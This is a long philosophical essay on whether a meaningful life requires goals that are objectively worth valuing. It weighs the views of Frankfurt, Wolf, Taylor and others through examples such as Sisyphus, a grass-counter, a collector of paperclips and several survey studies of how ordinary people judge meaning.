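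Frankfurt supports this with a regress. He says a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since some differences are trivial. To know whether that difference is important, we need to know whether it makes an important difference in turn, and so on. He thinks the regress can stop only at something the person actually cares about. An objectivist would stop it elsewhere, perhaps by saying that relieving someone's agony is important in itself. The regress shows that judgements of importance must end somewhere, but Frankfurt needs another argument to show that they end in what the person cares about.

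Frankfurt's own example tests the view most severely. In *The importance of what we care about*, Frankfurt (1982) imagines a man who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt agrees that the man is making a mistake. Because the man cares about avoiding the cracks, it really is important to him, and he is right to think so. His mistake is to care about it in the first place, which gives importance to something that isn't worth caring about.

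Frankfurt explains the man's mistake by looking at his other concerns. It isn't important to the man that avoiding cracks should be important to him, because the habit takes up his attention and serves nothing else he cares about. So the claim that some things aren't worth caring about need not concede to objectivism that there is a standard of worth independent of what people care about.

If that is what makes avoiding cracks unworthy, the same activity could be worth caring about for somebody else. Rawls's grass-counter has no other pleasure. Frankfurt thinks that people can't help caring about avoiding endless boredom, so it is important to the grass-counter to have something to care about, and counting is the only candidate. By Frankfurt's standard, counting grass is worth his while. So Frankfurt doesn't concede objectivism by calling the avoidance of cracks unworthy, but the thought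 behind objectivism remains. Suppose that a man gives up nothing by avoiding cracks, and that doing so makes a dull walk to work slightly less dull. Frankfurt's explanation of the mistake no longer applies, and most of us would still think that the man was devoting himself to something that didn't deserve it.

Frankfurt sets a limit on what people can sensibly care about. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt replies that anyone who really had this preference would be a lunatic, even if his logic were perfect. The same applies to someone who loves death, disability or misery for its own sake. He has made no error, but his will is "deformed" by comparison with what human beings can't help caring about. Counting grass seems to be within Frankfurt's limit, since the grass-counter isn't seeking boredom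 or misery and we can follow his reasoning once we know what he likes.

*The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) argues against Frankfurt's claim that caring about something always makes it important, because caring can blind a person to what is really important to him. For example, a man devoted to counting blades of grass might miss his sister's last weeks because he was out counting. If he also loved his sister, Frankfurt can agree that he got his priorities wrong, since people often misjudge what they love most. But if he never cared about her, Frankfurt must say that the missed weeks were unimportant to him, however much they mattered to her.

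### Whether the origin of a value matters

Sisyphus might meet all these conditions even if the gods gave him his love of stones. Taylor gives him a compulsive desire to roll them, which leaves open whether he is glad to have it. If he hates the desire, he is like the compulsive counter. Suppose instead that he loves rolling stones without reservation. Philosophers of autonomy, or a person's government of her own life, disagree about whether the way he came by this love affects whether it is his own.

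On the structural view, whether an agent values a goal authentically depends only on how her desires are arranged now. Frankfurt holds that a person makes a trait her own by identifying with it, even if she had no part in producing it. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that we are responsible for our characters because our earlier choices helped to form them. Frankfurt adds that causes outside a person's control, or blind chance, could produce a will in complete harmony with itself, and that such a will would be free. On this view, Sisyphus values his stones authentically even if the gods gave him both his love of stones and his wish to have that love.

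Historical views hold that whether a person values something authentically depends partly on how she came to value it. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), describes two gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has made herself exceptionally hard-working. Beth values other things more, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. She wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann is, and just as pleased about it. The structural view implies that the two women are equally autonomous in their devotion, but Mele thinks Beth's is not autonomous. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposes that, roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way she acquired it had she been paying attention at the time.

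Beth would presumably have resisted, but Sisyphus, who faced an eternity of labour that he hated, could well have begged for the injection. In that case, his love of stones passes Christman's test. On this view, authenticity depends on whether the person would have objected, even if someone else implanted the value.

Nobody had a chance to object to the desires evolution gave us, yet the wish to stay alive hardly seems foreign to the people who have it. The lack of intention behind natural selection doesn't seem to explain why this wish differs from the values instilled by the gods and the dean, who do have intentions. If lightning had rearranged Beth's brain in the same way, we would have much the same doubts about her new values, even though no one would be to blame.

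Parents do try to shape what their children care about, as a father does when he takes his son out counting lawns every Sunday. Unlike the brainwashers, he usually has to rely on the boy's own growing understanding, and he leaves him able to object at fifteen. But a three-year-old understands very little, and some values take hold before a child can judge any of them.

The main objection to historical views is that people don't choose their first values. They would need a standard to choose them by, and that standard would be a value they already had. So if a value must have a self-chosen history to be a person's own, nobody has values of their own.

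A designer who makes a new agent and installs its first values intends the result, as the gods did, but he doesn't override anything. Christman's question has no clear answer here, because nobody existed beforehand to resist. The same is true of a newborn child. A defender of the historical view can say that an implanted value fails to be one's own only when implanting it bypassed values and judgement that the person already had. This explains our doubts about Beth, and it allows values that come from evolution, early upbringing or a designer to be one's own.

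The defender might want to add a stricter requirement, that an agent be able to give up its first values later. That would exclude an agent whose designer had fixed its goal permanently, but it would also exclude many parents. Frankfurt says that a wholehearted lover can't bring herself even to try to stop loving, and a mother's love for her child doesn't seem any less her own because of this. It would be safer to require only that the agent can reflect on the value.

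Our doubts about Beth seem to concern what the dean took from her. If so, they give us no reason to think that installing a value is enough to stop it from being the agent's own. Our doubts may also fade with time. After thirty years of teaching and writing, Beth has a long history with philosophy, and a thick subjectivist could say that it has become a source of meaning for her even though her interest in it began with brainwashing.

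None of these origins makes a goal less arbitrary. Natural selection, for example, explains why we want to live without giving us a reason to live.

### Wiggins and the will that wants reasons

So far we have looked at the agent from the outside, but Wiggins's remark that the will craves objective reasons concerns her own point of view. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he grants that it might *appear* that whatever the will treats as a good reason is a good reason for it, but says that the will itself wants reasons that would be good even if it hadn't adopted them.

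Calhoun's account requires an agent to judge that he has good reason to value his goal, but allows that judgement to be mistaken. Suppose a man who counts blades of grass judges that he has good reason to value counting. If his only reason is that he does value it, the judgement adds little to caring about it. If he thinks counting would be worth valuing whether or not he valued it, he believes its value is objective, and he may be wrong. Calhoun can accept this, but the man was trying to judge correctly and would not be satisfied to hear that his best judgement was enough.

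Kauppinen makes this point with Tolstoy's crisis. Tolstoy was educating his children and improving the lives of peasants, and by his own values he had most reason to do these things. Knowing this didn't help him, because he had begun to doubt whether the reasons were genuine. Calhoun discusses people who become estranged from their own values, as when someone loses a religious faith, so she can explain why Tolstoy lost heart, but Kauppinen thinks she can't explain what he was worried about.

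A subjectivist can follow Frankfurt and answer that the will does need something it can't change at its own convenience, but can find this within itself, because we can't decide what to love. Frankfurt says that because our deepest concerns are outside our voluntary control, they are objective in the only sense we need. He suspects that we feel the force of our own love and mistake it for a feature of the thing we love. We can still misunderstand what we love, overlook a conflict with something else we love, or be mistaken about whether we love it at all. Once we have settled these matters, he says, there is "nothing else to get right". Frankfurt might add that Tolstoy demanded a reason for living only because his natural love of life had faded.

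That diagnosis may be correct, but a question asked out of depression can still be a good one. The more persuasive part of the reply is that love often survives reflection. A father who comes to believe that his daughter matters to him only because he loves her will not usually love her any less. This shows that a will can persist without objective reasons, which is all the subjectivist needs if Wiggins's point is about motivation.

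An objectivist will say that the father is a convenient example, since his daughter is worth loving whatever he believes about why she matters. If the man who avoids cracks is told that the only reason for his habit is that he cares about it, he may well give it up. Frankfurt could say that the man never loved the habit. But the man might instead have realized that it wasn't worth loving, and an account based only on his will can't distinguish these explanations.

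## The case that the goal must be worth valuing

Most of us think that avoiding cracks in the pavement isn't worth devoting yourself to, even if the habit is harmless. Wolf built a theory of meaning around this thought in two 2007 lectures, published as a book in 2010 with comments by four other writers. She begins with a view she thinks is half right.

### From fulfilment to fitting fulfilment

People who can't decide what to do with their lives often hear that they should find and pursue their passion. Wolf calls the idea behind this advice the Fulfillment View. It holds that what matters is the feeling people have when they do what they love, the opposite of boredom and alienation. Riding a roller coaster or finding a great dress on sale is fun but not fulfilling, and someone who has plenty of fun can still feel that her life is empty. Fulfilling activities, such as nursing a sick friend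 or training for a triathlon, can make people tired and anxious. People willingly put up with this, which suggests that fulfillment is an important good distinct from pleasure.

But if only the feeling of fulfilment matters, a woman who found smoking marijuana all day as fulfilling as a surgeon finds operating would have just as good a life. Wolf doubts this, and she has the same doubt about people who find fulfilment in solving Sudoku puzzles, doting on a goldfish or copying out *War and Peace*. She admits that not everyone will share her reaction, partly because we dislike judging lives that resemble real ones, especially when the people living them are content. So she turns to Sisyphus Fulfilled, whose situation is so unlike ours that we can judge his life without feeling rude.

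The gods' drug has cured Sisyphus of boredom, but his work is as futile as ever. Many people feel that his life still lacks something. Since we can assume that his experience is as good as it can be, whatever his life lacks must lie outside it.

This argument works best against Hauskeller and others who think only experience counts. Svensson can agree that experience isn't all that counts, but he will struggle to say what Sisyphus is missing, because Sisyphus wants to roll the stone and does roll it. If Sisyphus also meets Svensson's conditions about identity, Svensson has to deny that Sisyphus is missing anything.

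Another piece of popular advice, to get involved in something larger than oneself, seems to identify the missing element. Wolf takes this to mean that we should get involved in something whose value comes from outside ourselves. "Larger" can't refer to size, since Sisyphus's stone may be enormous. The thing needn't be more important than the person either, because a man who cares for his disabled wife can have a meaningful life although she matters no more than he does.

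Wolf thinks that combining the two pieces of advice is not enough, because a life can be fulfilling and contribute to something of independent value without being meaningful. Suppose Sisyphus is fulfilled by rolling his stone, and the stone happens to frighten off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village, but he neither knows nor cares. He meets both conditions, yet Wolf sees no more reason to call his life meaningful than if there were no vultures. The same goes for a marijuana smoker whose smoke drifts next door and eases the pain of a neighbour with AIDS.

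These cases lack a link between the two conditions. On Wolf's own view, fitting fulfilment, a life has meaning to the extent that the person loves things worthy of love and engages with them positively, for example by creating, protecting or honouring them. If someone told Sisyphus about the vultures, and he began to roll the stone for the villagers' sake, he would meet this requirement. He would make the same movements and the villagers would be just as safe, but he would now care about what made the work worth doing.

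A pure objectivist could reply that a Sisyphus who saves a village every day has some meaning in his life even if he doesn't know it. That seems possible, and the vulture example may not persuade everyone that accidental good adds no meaning to a life. But it is harder to deny that his life would have more meaning if he knew and cared.

### Deluded or diminished

Wolf questions whether the gods did Sisyphus a favour at all. She can think of only two explanations for how anyone could find it fulfilling to roll a stone for ever. The drug may have given him delusions, so that he sees something in the work that isn't there. Or it may have dulled his mind, so that he no longer notices how tedious and futile the work is, and can't compare it with better things he might have been doing. Either way, he is worse off in at least one respect than the unhappy Sisyphus of the myth, who sees his situation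 clearly. People who agree with John Stuart Mill that a dissatisfied human being is better off than a satisfied pig may think that he is worse off overall. Wolf doesn't insist on this, because others may think that if he has to roll the stone anyway, he might as well enjoy it.

She finds delusion the more plausible explanation because she thinks fulfilment involves a judgement. To find something fulfilling, a person must see it as good in some way that doesn't depend on their liking it. That is why we wouldn't naturally call eating a perfectly ripe peach fulfilling, however intense the pleasure. If this is right, Sisyphus must mistakenly think there is something good about rolling the stone.

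The claim fits some cases well. A teacher who came to believe that her lessons did her pupils no good would probably stop finding the work fulfilling, even if she still enjoyed standing in front of a class. A less clear case is a retired engineer who spends twenty years building a model of a railway junction. He might cheerfully admit that it is of no use or interest to anyone else, and say that nothing has ever fulfilled him so much. Wolf could reply that the engineer must at least think good craftsmanship is worth something. Perhaps he does, but it would be odd to insist on it if he says he has never thought about it.

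Even if Wolf is right about fulfilment, Sisyphus can love his work without being fulfilled in her sense. The drug could have changed only what he likes, just as an adult can come to like olives without acquiring false beliefs about them or becoming less intelligent. Rawls's grass-counter already seems to be like this, since he can solve difficult mathematical problems and needn't have any false beliefs about grass. Wolf can say that he enjoys counting but doesn't find it fulfilling. But Frankfurt doesn't require fulfilment, and he thinks we can love something without having a high opinion of it, so a clear-headed man who loves counting grass meets his conditions for a meaningful life.

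Robert Adams, a philosopher otherwise sympathetic to Wolf's theory, asks in his comment why it requires fulfilment as well as love. He gives the example of Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler and lead a coup on 20 July 1944. Late that evening, when Stauffenberg knew the plot had failed, someone who spoke to him thought he looked "indescribably sad". He can hardly have felt fulfilled, but Adams finds the last year of his life extremely meaningful.

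Wolf largely agrees. She now says that a range of attitudes, including love, can supply the subjective side of meaning. She keeps fulfilment in the range because love isn't always enough. A conscript may love his country, or a housewife her family, and still feel trapped in what they do every day.

This concession weakens the dilemma. If love without fulfilment can sometimes be enough, it no longer follows that anyone with the right attitude to stone-rolling has misjudged it. Wolf could say that the right kind of love also involves seeing its object as valuable. She approvingly mentions Anabella Zagura's proposal that valuing something is a commitment to seeing it as valuable, rather than a belief or desire. But if valuing isn't a belief, it is less clear that valuing stone-rolling can be a delusion.

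The charge of delusion also assumes that there is a kind of worth that Sisyphus's love doesn't create and that rolling the stone lacks. A subjectivist may deny that any such worth exists. So the dilemma is better at explaining why his contentment bothers us than at persuading someone it doesn't bother. But it does raise a problem for subjectivists who think that nothing has independent worth. If fulfilled people usually believe that what they do has such worth, these subjectivists have to say that most fulfilled people are deceived about what they love.

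### Why worth should matter to us

Even if worth is what Sisyphus lacks, we can still ask why anyone should want it. Wolf points out that human beings tend to look at themselves from the outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel explored in *The View from Nowhere*. We also need to think well of ourselves. Someone with both traits will naturally want her life to look good from the outside as well as from the inside.

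Wolf thinks that this doesn't fully explain how strongly people feel about it. Some people despair at the thought that a life is like a bubble, which will burst and leave no trace. She connects such feelings with our wish not to be alone. If a woman fights injustice or preserves a historic building, other people can appreciate her work, which makes her part of a community, if only in thought. A scientist whose colleagues all dismiss her research may keep going because she believes that it is good and that others will see this one day.

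According to Wolf, we don't satisfy these interests by feeling that we have. A man who wants not to be alone doesn't get what he wants by falsely believing that he has company. In the same way, someone who wants her life to be valuable wants more than to think it is.

The comparison is persuasive, but a man who wants company wants actual people, and they needn't be doing anything worthwhile. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who also commented on the lectures, thinks people resemble bees in their need to belong to a large group. He cites the historian William McNeill, who spent weeks drilling in the army. The drilling seemed pointless, but when the men finally moved in unison, McNeill felt a profound sense of well-being and personal enlargement. If fifty grass-counters met regularly to compare totals, they would not be alone, and they could admire one another's work.

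Wolf would have to say that the fifty still lack something, and she argues that if one person can be wrong about what is valuable, so can five thousand. Her case then depends mostly on the idea of looking at ourselves from the outside. She needs a standpoint from which counting grass looks pointless but philosophy and basketball don't. But Nagel himself thought that all human lives look absurd if we step back far enough.

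Critics may also suspect that only comfortable and reflective people worry about meaning. Wolf replies that an interest can be important even if people don't notice it until they have enough to eat, and that someone whose life is meaningful may never need to think about meaning. Concern about meaning does seem widespread. Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026), in *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, surveyed 2,608 people of working age in the Netherlands, and almost half considered a meaningful life at least as important as a happy one. People with more education rated meaning somewhat higher, but all the major demographic groups thought it was important.

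The same survey asked people to say in their own words what they find important for a meaningful life. Common answers included work, helping others and contributing to society. For a happy life, people often mentioned health, peace of mind and financial security. These answers fit the idea that people associate meaning with something outside themselves. But someone can want to help others without caring how her life looks from the outside. We also can't learn much from a survey in a rich country about people who struggle to feed their families.

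Wolf claims only that the interests she describes are pervasive, so the grass-counter may not have them. She could still say that his life has little meaning, but she would find it harder to explain why that should bother him.

None of this implies that people should do things in order to make their lives meaningful. Nomy Arpaly, another commentator, says that a man who helps his wife because loving her gives his life meaning has had, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Wolf agrees. She visits her brother in hospital for his sake, and any meaning the visit adds to her life results from her love and is not her reason for going. So a man who counted grass to give his life meaning would be going about it the wrong way, whether or not counting grass is worthwhile.

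### 3,732 hairs

In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), Charles Taylor argues for a standard outside the agent. He claims that our features and choices are significant only against a background we didn't choose, which includes history, nature and the needs of other people. He discusses people who want to define themselves by what makes them different from everyone else. A man may be the only person in the world with exactly 3,732 hairs, but this can't define him, because the number makes no difference to anything. Having that many hairs could be significant if 3,732 were a sacred number in his society. Later writers turned the example into the project of keeping the number constant.

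He also thinks that people who value choice above everything else undermine their own ideal. If options mattered only because people chose them, any option would matter as much as any other once chosen, and people would have no reason to choose carefully. We may admire a woman for deciding for herself whether to become a nun or a soldier, because so much depends on it, but we wouldn't admire her for deciding whether to have 3,732 hairs or 3,733.

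This is a good argument against the idea that we make things significant by choosing them, but Frankfurt doesn't hold that idea. He thinks that what a person already can't help loving can provide the background for her choices. On this view, if the hair-keeper can't help loving the number 3,732, he has a great deal at stake whenever he combs his hair. The sacred number is also a problem for Charles Taylor. If a society can make a number significant by revering it, the significance still comes from people's attitudes, just not one person's alone. To rule this out, Taylor would have to add that a whole society can revere the wrong things.

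### Who's to say?

Many people worry that if some goals aren't worth loving, someone has to decide which, and that philosophers who try may end up praising the tastes of people like themselves. Wolf shares the concern and admits that her examples reflect her "bourgeois American values". When critics ask who's to say which projects are valuable, she answers, "No one in particular." She thinks professional ethicists have no special expertise here. Anyone can ask which activities are worthwhile, and we will probably answer better if we pool our experience and remember how often people have been wrong. As an example of such a mistake, she imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking that he was wasting his time with his guitar. She also doesn't aim to rank people's lives.

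This reply rightly separates the question of whether some goals are worthier than others from the question of whom we should trust to identify them. A doctor's arrogance about a diagnosis doesn't show that the patient has no disease. But the Dylan example is less helpful than it looks, because a subjectivist can explain it too. Perhaps his mother's mistake was to overlook how much he loved playing.

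In practice, Wolf is generous about what counts as valuable. She expects that almost anything large numbers of people have valued for a long time is valuable, and she is unsure even about speed-eating contests and flagpole-sitting. So the charge of elitism doesn't fit her very well. A fairer complaint, which she accepts, is that she gives little guidance about hard cases.

Sometimes people can't tell whether their own goals are worth valuing. John Koethe, a poet and philosopher, describes a banquet held in Picasso's studio in 1908 in honour of the painter Henri Rousseau. Some have interpreted the evening as an elaborate joke at Rousseau's expense. Rousseau told Picasso that the two of them were the great painters of the era. Critics now consider Rousseau an important modernist, but things might have seemed much the same to him if he had been a deluded hack. Koethe thinks that ambitious artists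 have to live with this uncertainty, and Wolf agrees.

Koethe's example shows why an objectivist will care about success as well as devotion. But it doesn't force us to be objectivists. If Rousseau's deepest desire was to paint great pictures, Svensson could also say that Rousseau's life would have had less meaning if he had painted bad ones.

A deeper doubt is whether there are any facts about worth. Wolf calls this "an unsolved problem in philosophy". She insists only that a person can be mistaken about what is valuable. She doesn't think that value could exist independently of the needs and capacities of conscious beings.

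Evers doubts that we need even a modest theory of objective value to explain the usual counterexamples, since his expressivist can make the same judgements about them. He also argues that beauty seems important for meaning, though he doubts that beauty is objective. If a composer's life gains meaning from the beauty of her music, and beauty depends on how people respond to things, then value that depends on people's responses can be enough to give a life meaning. Wolf could accept much of this, since she needs only the claim that Sisyphus's own response doesn't settle whether his stone is worth rolling.

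### Explaining the odd cases without worth

Arpaly and Haidt agree with Wolf that the odd lives are unlikely to be meaningful, but they think we can explain this without mentioning worth. According to Arpaly, a normal adult who gets full satisfaction in life from a goldfish "does not exist". People who say that only a pet gives their lives meaning are often wrong about the facts, as when someone claims that only her cat understands her. If the goldfish lover has no such illusions, we suspect something else is wrong. She has no close relationships, learns nothing and uses little of her brain. She may be depressed, or some failure may have hurt her so badly that she no longer wants to try anything difficult.

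Arpaly contrasts her with a child who has an intellectual disability and lives in an institution. He becomes fascinated by goldfish he sees on television and learns, with help and immense effort, to look after his own. He is working at the limit of his abilities, people come to see the fish, and he is proud of himself. It isn't strange to say that the goldfish gives his life meaning. We can explain the difference between him and her by what human beings need, without supposing that his goldfish is more valuable than hers.

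Haidt makes a similar point using "vital engagement", an idea from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and his students. Vital engagement begins when an activity absorbs someone, who then builds knowledge, friendships and a sense of identity around it over the years. One of Haidt's students had loved riding horses since childhood. She had studied the history of horses, most of her close friends were riders, and she had chosen her university for its riding team. Haidt doubts that many people have built such a life around racing lawnmowers or sitting on flagpoles. He also worries that a successful theory of objective value might imply that his student's riding is meaningless, since it does nothing for anybody else.

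These comments weaken the counterexamples. Rawls tells us that the grass-counter enjoys counting and can't feasibly be changed, but we may not quite believe it, and our sense that something is missing may come from a suspicion that he is lonely. We can instead imagine that he has a happy marriage, good friends and mathematical work that interests him, and counts grass on Saturdays. We would stop worrying about him, but the counting would still seem to add much less meaning to his life than the marriage does. Arpaly can explain this too, because a marriage meets more human needs than counting grass does.

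Wolf replies that such an explanation is no longer purely subjective, since someone whose friends only pretend to like her has not met her need for friendship, however satisfied she feels. The explanation relies on human nature instead of objective value, and Wolf asks what is so good about doing what comes naturally. Someone's nature could be belligerent or imitative, and rising above it to do something wonderful would surely add meaning to her life too.

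She also says that a meaningful life should be one that the person living it can be proud of, but fulfilling human needs may be good for someone without giving them anything to be proud of. Arpaly and Haidt might answer that pride is a different subject. This looks like another case of the pattern Calhoun noticed, in which each side thinks the other has stopped talking about meaning.

Wolf says that nobody has the authority to declare the student's horse-riding worthless, and that the student may be able to explain its value to people who can't yet see it. Asking whether riding deserves so much of her life would do her no harm, and philosophers ask the same about philosophy. If she decided that riding didn't have much worth, she could still do it for fun. Most people have several sources of meaning, so she needn't give up an activity merely because it isn't one of them.

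Wolf uses her critics' examples to develop her own theory. Throwing a ball into a hoop while other people try to stop you is presumably not especially valuable. But people became interested in doing it, and basketball now gives them skills to improve, traditions to share and friends to play with. So an interest in something with no special value can lead people to create something valuable. Wolf thinks this may be true of crossword puzzles and even lawnmower racing.

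This brings her closer to the thick subjectivists. The grass-counter with forty-eight years of notebooks has also built something around his interest, and he would have built more if he had taught others his method. So fewer odd lives are meaningless on this view than her first examples suggested.

### How ordinary people judge

Wolf needs her readers to agree that something is missing from these lives. She follows Aristotle in starting with what most people, or the wise, believe, and she argues that her view reconciles common beliefs about meaning. So evidence about what people believe is relevant to her case.

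For *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (2021), Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson ran six experiments in which 2,539 participants judged how meaningful other people's lives were. Two of the experiments compared a person's feelings of interest, engagement and fulfilment with the objective conditions of the person's life, such as its effects on others. The feelings and the conditions each contributed independently to how meaningful participants thought the life was. In two more experiments, participants thought that positive feelings made a life more meaningful even when they came from senseless activities, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two, participants didn't consider the lives of people who did morally bad things meaningful, even if those people felt fulfilled.

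The dictionary case closely resembles Wolf's example of copying *War and Peace*, and the results are awkward for almost everyone. Subjectivists have to explain why a life's effects on others changed participants' judgments, and Wolf has to explain why fulfilment did so even when there was nothing worth being fulfilled by. Participants seem to have added the two factors together, which is even more permissive than the two-part view that Wolf's vulture example was supposed to refute.

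However, "more meaningful" doesn't imply "meaningful". People could rate a contented dictionary-copier higher than a miserable one and still rate both low. The finding is evidence against the claim that fulfilment in a senseless activity adds no meaning, but it doesn't show that people would agree with Richard Taylor about Sisyphus.

In *What makes a life meaningful?* (2022), Fuhrer and Cova report an experiment based directly on Wolf's work. Participants judged people's lives more meaningful when those people were successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals. A second study, addressing Kauppinen's objection to Wolf, found that the order of the elements in a life also mattered, as did whether they formed a coherent whole.

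That suggests another reason why Sisyphus's life may seem meaningless. All his days are the same and nothing he does leads to anything else, so his life has no shape. If he built a temple, his life would have a story as well as a worthwhile result. Someone who thinks his life lacks meaning may therefore be responding to the repetition, either instead of or as well as the lack of worth.

Berendsen and colleagues also asked each person in their Dutch survey to rate the lives of three fictional forty-year-olds. They randomly varied each character's gender, income, family situation, line of work and dedication to the job. Dedication substantially increased how meaningful people thought a life was, and so did working in healthcare or education instead of industry. A higher income made characters' lives seem happier but not more meaningful. Both the attitude to the work and the kind of work made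 a difference, which is encouraging for a hybrid theory. But all the characters had ordinary jobs, so we can't infer much about people who count blades of grass.

The survey gives some support to the worry about elitism. Parents saw more meaning in having children than non-parents did, and people who worked in education had a higher opinion of that sector than others did. But finance workers shared the general view that finance offers less meaning than almost any other sector. People may tend to favour lives like their own, or parents may know more about what is valuable in bringing up children. Wolf recommends consulting the people most familiar with an activity.

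Experiments like these can show how people use the word "meaningful" and whether philosophers who write "we" are speaking for many others, but not whether people's judgements are correct. Wolf thinks that whole societies can be wrong about value, and she is less interested in capturing every use of the word than in understanding what a good life should contain.

It can also be hard to tell which sense of "meaningful" participants have in mind. Suppose that half of them rate how meaningful the dictionary-copier's life feels to him, and the other half rate how significant it is. The average rating will then depend on both his feelings and what he achieves, even if no participant thinks that both matter. Arpaly's doubts about the goldfish lover also apply here, since participants who read that a man finds copying out a dictionary fulfilling may assume that he is learning the words.

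## Tests a purpose must pass to be objectively worthwhile

People who agree that copying out a dictionary is a poor thing to devote one's life to may still disagree about why. One may object that nobody needs the copy, another that copying takes little skill. Wolf has no complete theory that would settle this, but she explains what sort of worth she means and suggests some signs of it. Other philosophers have proposed a single principle instead.

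### Two kinds of independence

Wolf thinks that a project's value must be partly independent of the person pursuing it, and she points out that this can mean two things. The first is that at least part of the good lies outside that person. Helping someone or writing a good book meets this condition, but eating fine chocolates or walking in the woods doesn't, because only the person doing it benefits. We can usually tell whether an activity meets the condition.

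Calling a project objectively worthwhile can also mean that the person's own opinion doesn't settle whether it is valuable. Wolf's examples include someone on drugs who finds it fascinating to count bathroom tiles, a new lawyer who thinks he is serving justice by defending an unscrupulous company, and a film star's assistant who believes that the nation has a stake in her employer's whims. Any of them might later decide that the activity had been empty. On Wolf's view, they would then be correcting a mistake, whereas someone who stops liking chocolate has only changed her tastes.

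Wolf notices that requiring the good to lie partly outside the agent has an odd consequence. If two friends nurse each other through an illness, each adds meaning to her life, but if each looks after herself, neither does, even though the same two people recover. Wolf replies that taking care of oneself is valuable, but not in the way that gives a life meaning. A meaningful life is one that wouldn't look pointless from an impartial standpoint, and from that standpoint one's own existence has no special status.

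This explains why a person's own recovery shouldn't count for more than her friend's, but not why it should count for less, since an impartial observer would welcome both equally. A woman who spends five years overcoming an addiction, alone and for her own sake, seems to have added meaning to her life. Wolf could say that the woman has developed her powers, which Wolf counts as valuable, but most of that value seems to be for the woman herself.

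Suppose a man wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. He has no use for them, and he spends money on them that he could have spent on himself. Any good in the paperclips lies outside him, so his project isn't self-centred in the way that a life of eating chocolates is, and it meets the requirement that the value not lie only in the agent's own benefit. But the paperclips can be outside him without being any good. He is convinced that they are good, and if his conviction were enough, he would meet both requirements. He fails only because the standard must be independent of his opinion, so we need to know what that standard is.

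### Usefulness

Wolf asks what unpromising projects lack, and observes that many of them are useless. Rolling Sisyphus's stone achieves nothing, and nobody needs another handwritten copy of *War and Peace*. She therefore conjectures that being useful makes an activity a better candidate for giving a life meaning. Making ordinary paperclips does quite well by this test, since they hold papers together cheaply and people can reuse them.

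But a useful thing is useful for something else, which may not be worth doing. If a factory's machine tools served only to make more machine tools, each tool would be useful, but we would still want to know what they were all for. At some point we have to reach something worth having for its own sake.

Wolf's list of valuable activities includes creating art, adding to our knowledge of the world and preserving a place of natural beauty, which she says seem valuable even if they don't obviously make any person or animal better off. A cellist who plays Bach alone in her flat, for example, isn't being useful to anybody. So uselessness may be a warning sign, but it can't be what makes a project worthless.

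### Challenge and the growth of one's powers

Many of the unpromising projects are also routine or mechanical, and would bore a normal person of moderate intelligence. Wolf suggests that a project is more suitable the more it challenges people or gives them opportunities to develop their abilities. This helps explain why she thinks well of the efforts of runners, cabinetmakers and pastry chefs. It also fits Rawls's generalisation that people enjoy activities more when they are more complex, although Wolf needs a claim about what is worth doing rather than what people enjoy.

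Some worthwhile activities aren't challenging in this way. Much of nursing an elderly mother is washing, lifting and waiting, and a daughter who is good at it may learn nothing new for months. The nursing wouldn't add more meaning to her life if her mother were heavier and so harder to lift. Conversely, the hardest sudokus are very challenging, yet Wolf uses sudokus as an example of an inadequate project.

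People can also make almost anything challenging by ruling out the easy way of doing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of golf in Greenberg's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024). A golfer could get a ball into eighteen holes by carrying it from one to the next, but she makes using a golf club part of the goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes a similar case, in which people still find climbing Everest exciting although they could ask a machine to teleport them.

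Someone who counts blades of grass could make the task harder by counting blindfolded, telling the blades apart by touch. His hobby would then demand real skill, but the total he wrote down would be worth no more than before. So challenge seems to affect the value of an activity but not the value of its goal. Golf, for example, may be well worth playing even though it doesn't matter where the ball ends up.

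### Proportion

Wolf admits that some of the odd projects may have independent value, since a goldfish's comfort may be worth something, and so may an extra copy of a masterpiece, even if libraries are full of them. She objects that these things aren't valuable enough to merit the time and energy the imagined people devote to them, particularly since those people could be doing so many other things.

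With this correction, we no longer need to claim that the odd projects are worth nothing at all. It also explains how a sensible goal can become foolish as it grows. The first thousand paperclips in an office save people some trouble. The next million mostly sit in boxes, and after that the clips are only in the way. Each clip takes about as much effort to make as the one before, while the benefit of another falls to nothing, so anyone who keeps making them will eventually put in more effort than the result is worth.

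It is hard to say what we should compare. If we compare effort with results, we will have to criticise a son who spends a whole afternoon finding a pillow that makes his dying father slightly more comfortable, though most people would admire him. If we compare a project with the alternatives, as Wolf's remark suggests, the verdict will depend on what else the person could do. A prisoner who devotes himself to a weed growing in the exercise yard may have nothing better to do, and we are unlikely to think that he cares about it too much. Rawls's grass-counter can't enjoy anything else, so he gives up less by counting than we would, although he could still spend his afternoons helping other people with their problems. Giving up less makes his counting less wasteful, but it doesn't give the grass totals any value.

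### Other people's welfare

Stevenson, in *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, proposes one principle to replace such a list. On this principle, a life gains meaning to the extent that it promotes or protects the well-being of other welfare subjects (beings whose lives can go well or badly for them), and becomes meaningless to the extent that it reduces their well-being or does nothing for it. The life's overall meaning depends on the balance between the two.

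The principle accounts for many of the standard examples. It implies that a nurse's life is meaningful and that the lives of the grass-counter and the ordinary Sisyphus are not, because they do nothing for anyone. Stevenson also denies that the person has to care about what she is doing. His principle therefore implies that the life of a Sisyphus who unknowingly protects a village from vultures has some meaning, though Wolf denies this.

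Wolf questions the definition of independent value as value to somebody else. Suppose a spectator loves watching Sisyphus roll his stone, or all the goldfish owner's neighbours are deeply concerned about the fish. If this makes Sisyphus's or the owner's life more meaningful, it is puzzling that an admirer should make so much difference when the person's own pleasure made none. Stevenson has to say that it does, at least a little, because the spectator's enjoyment is part of the spectator's well-being.

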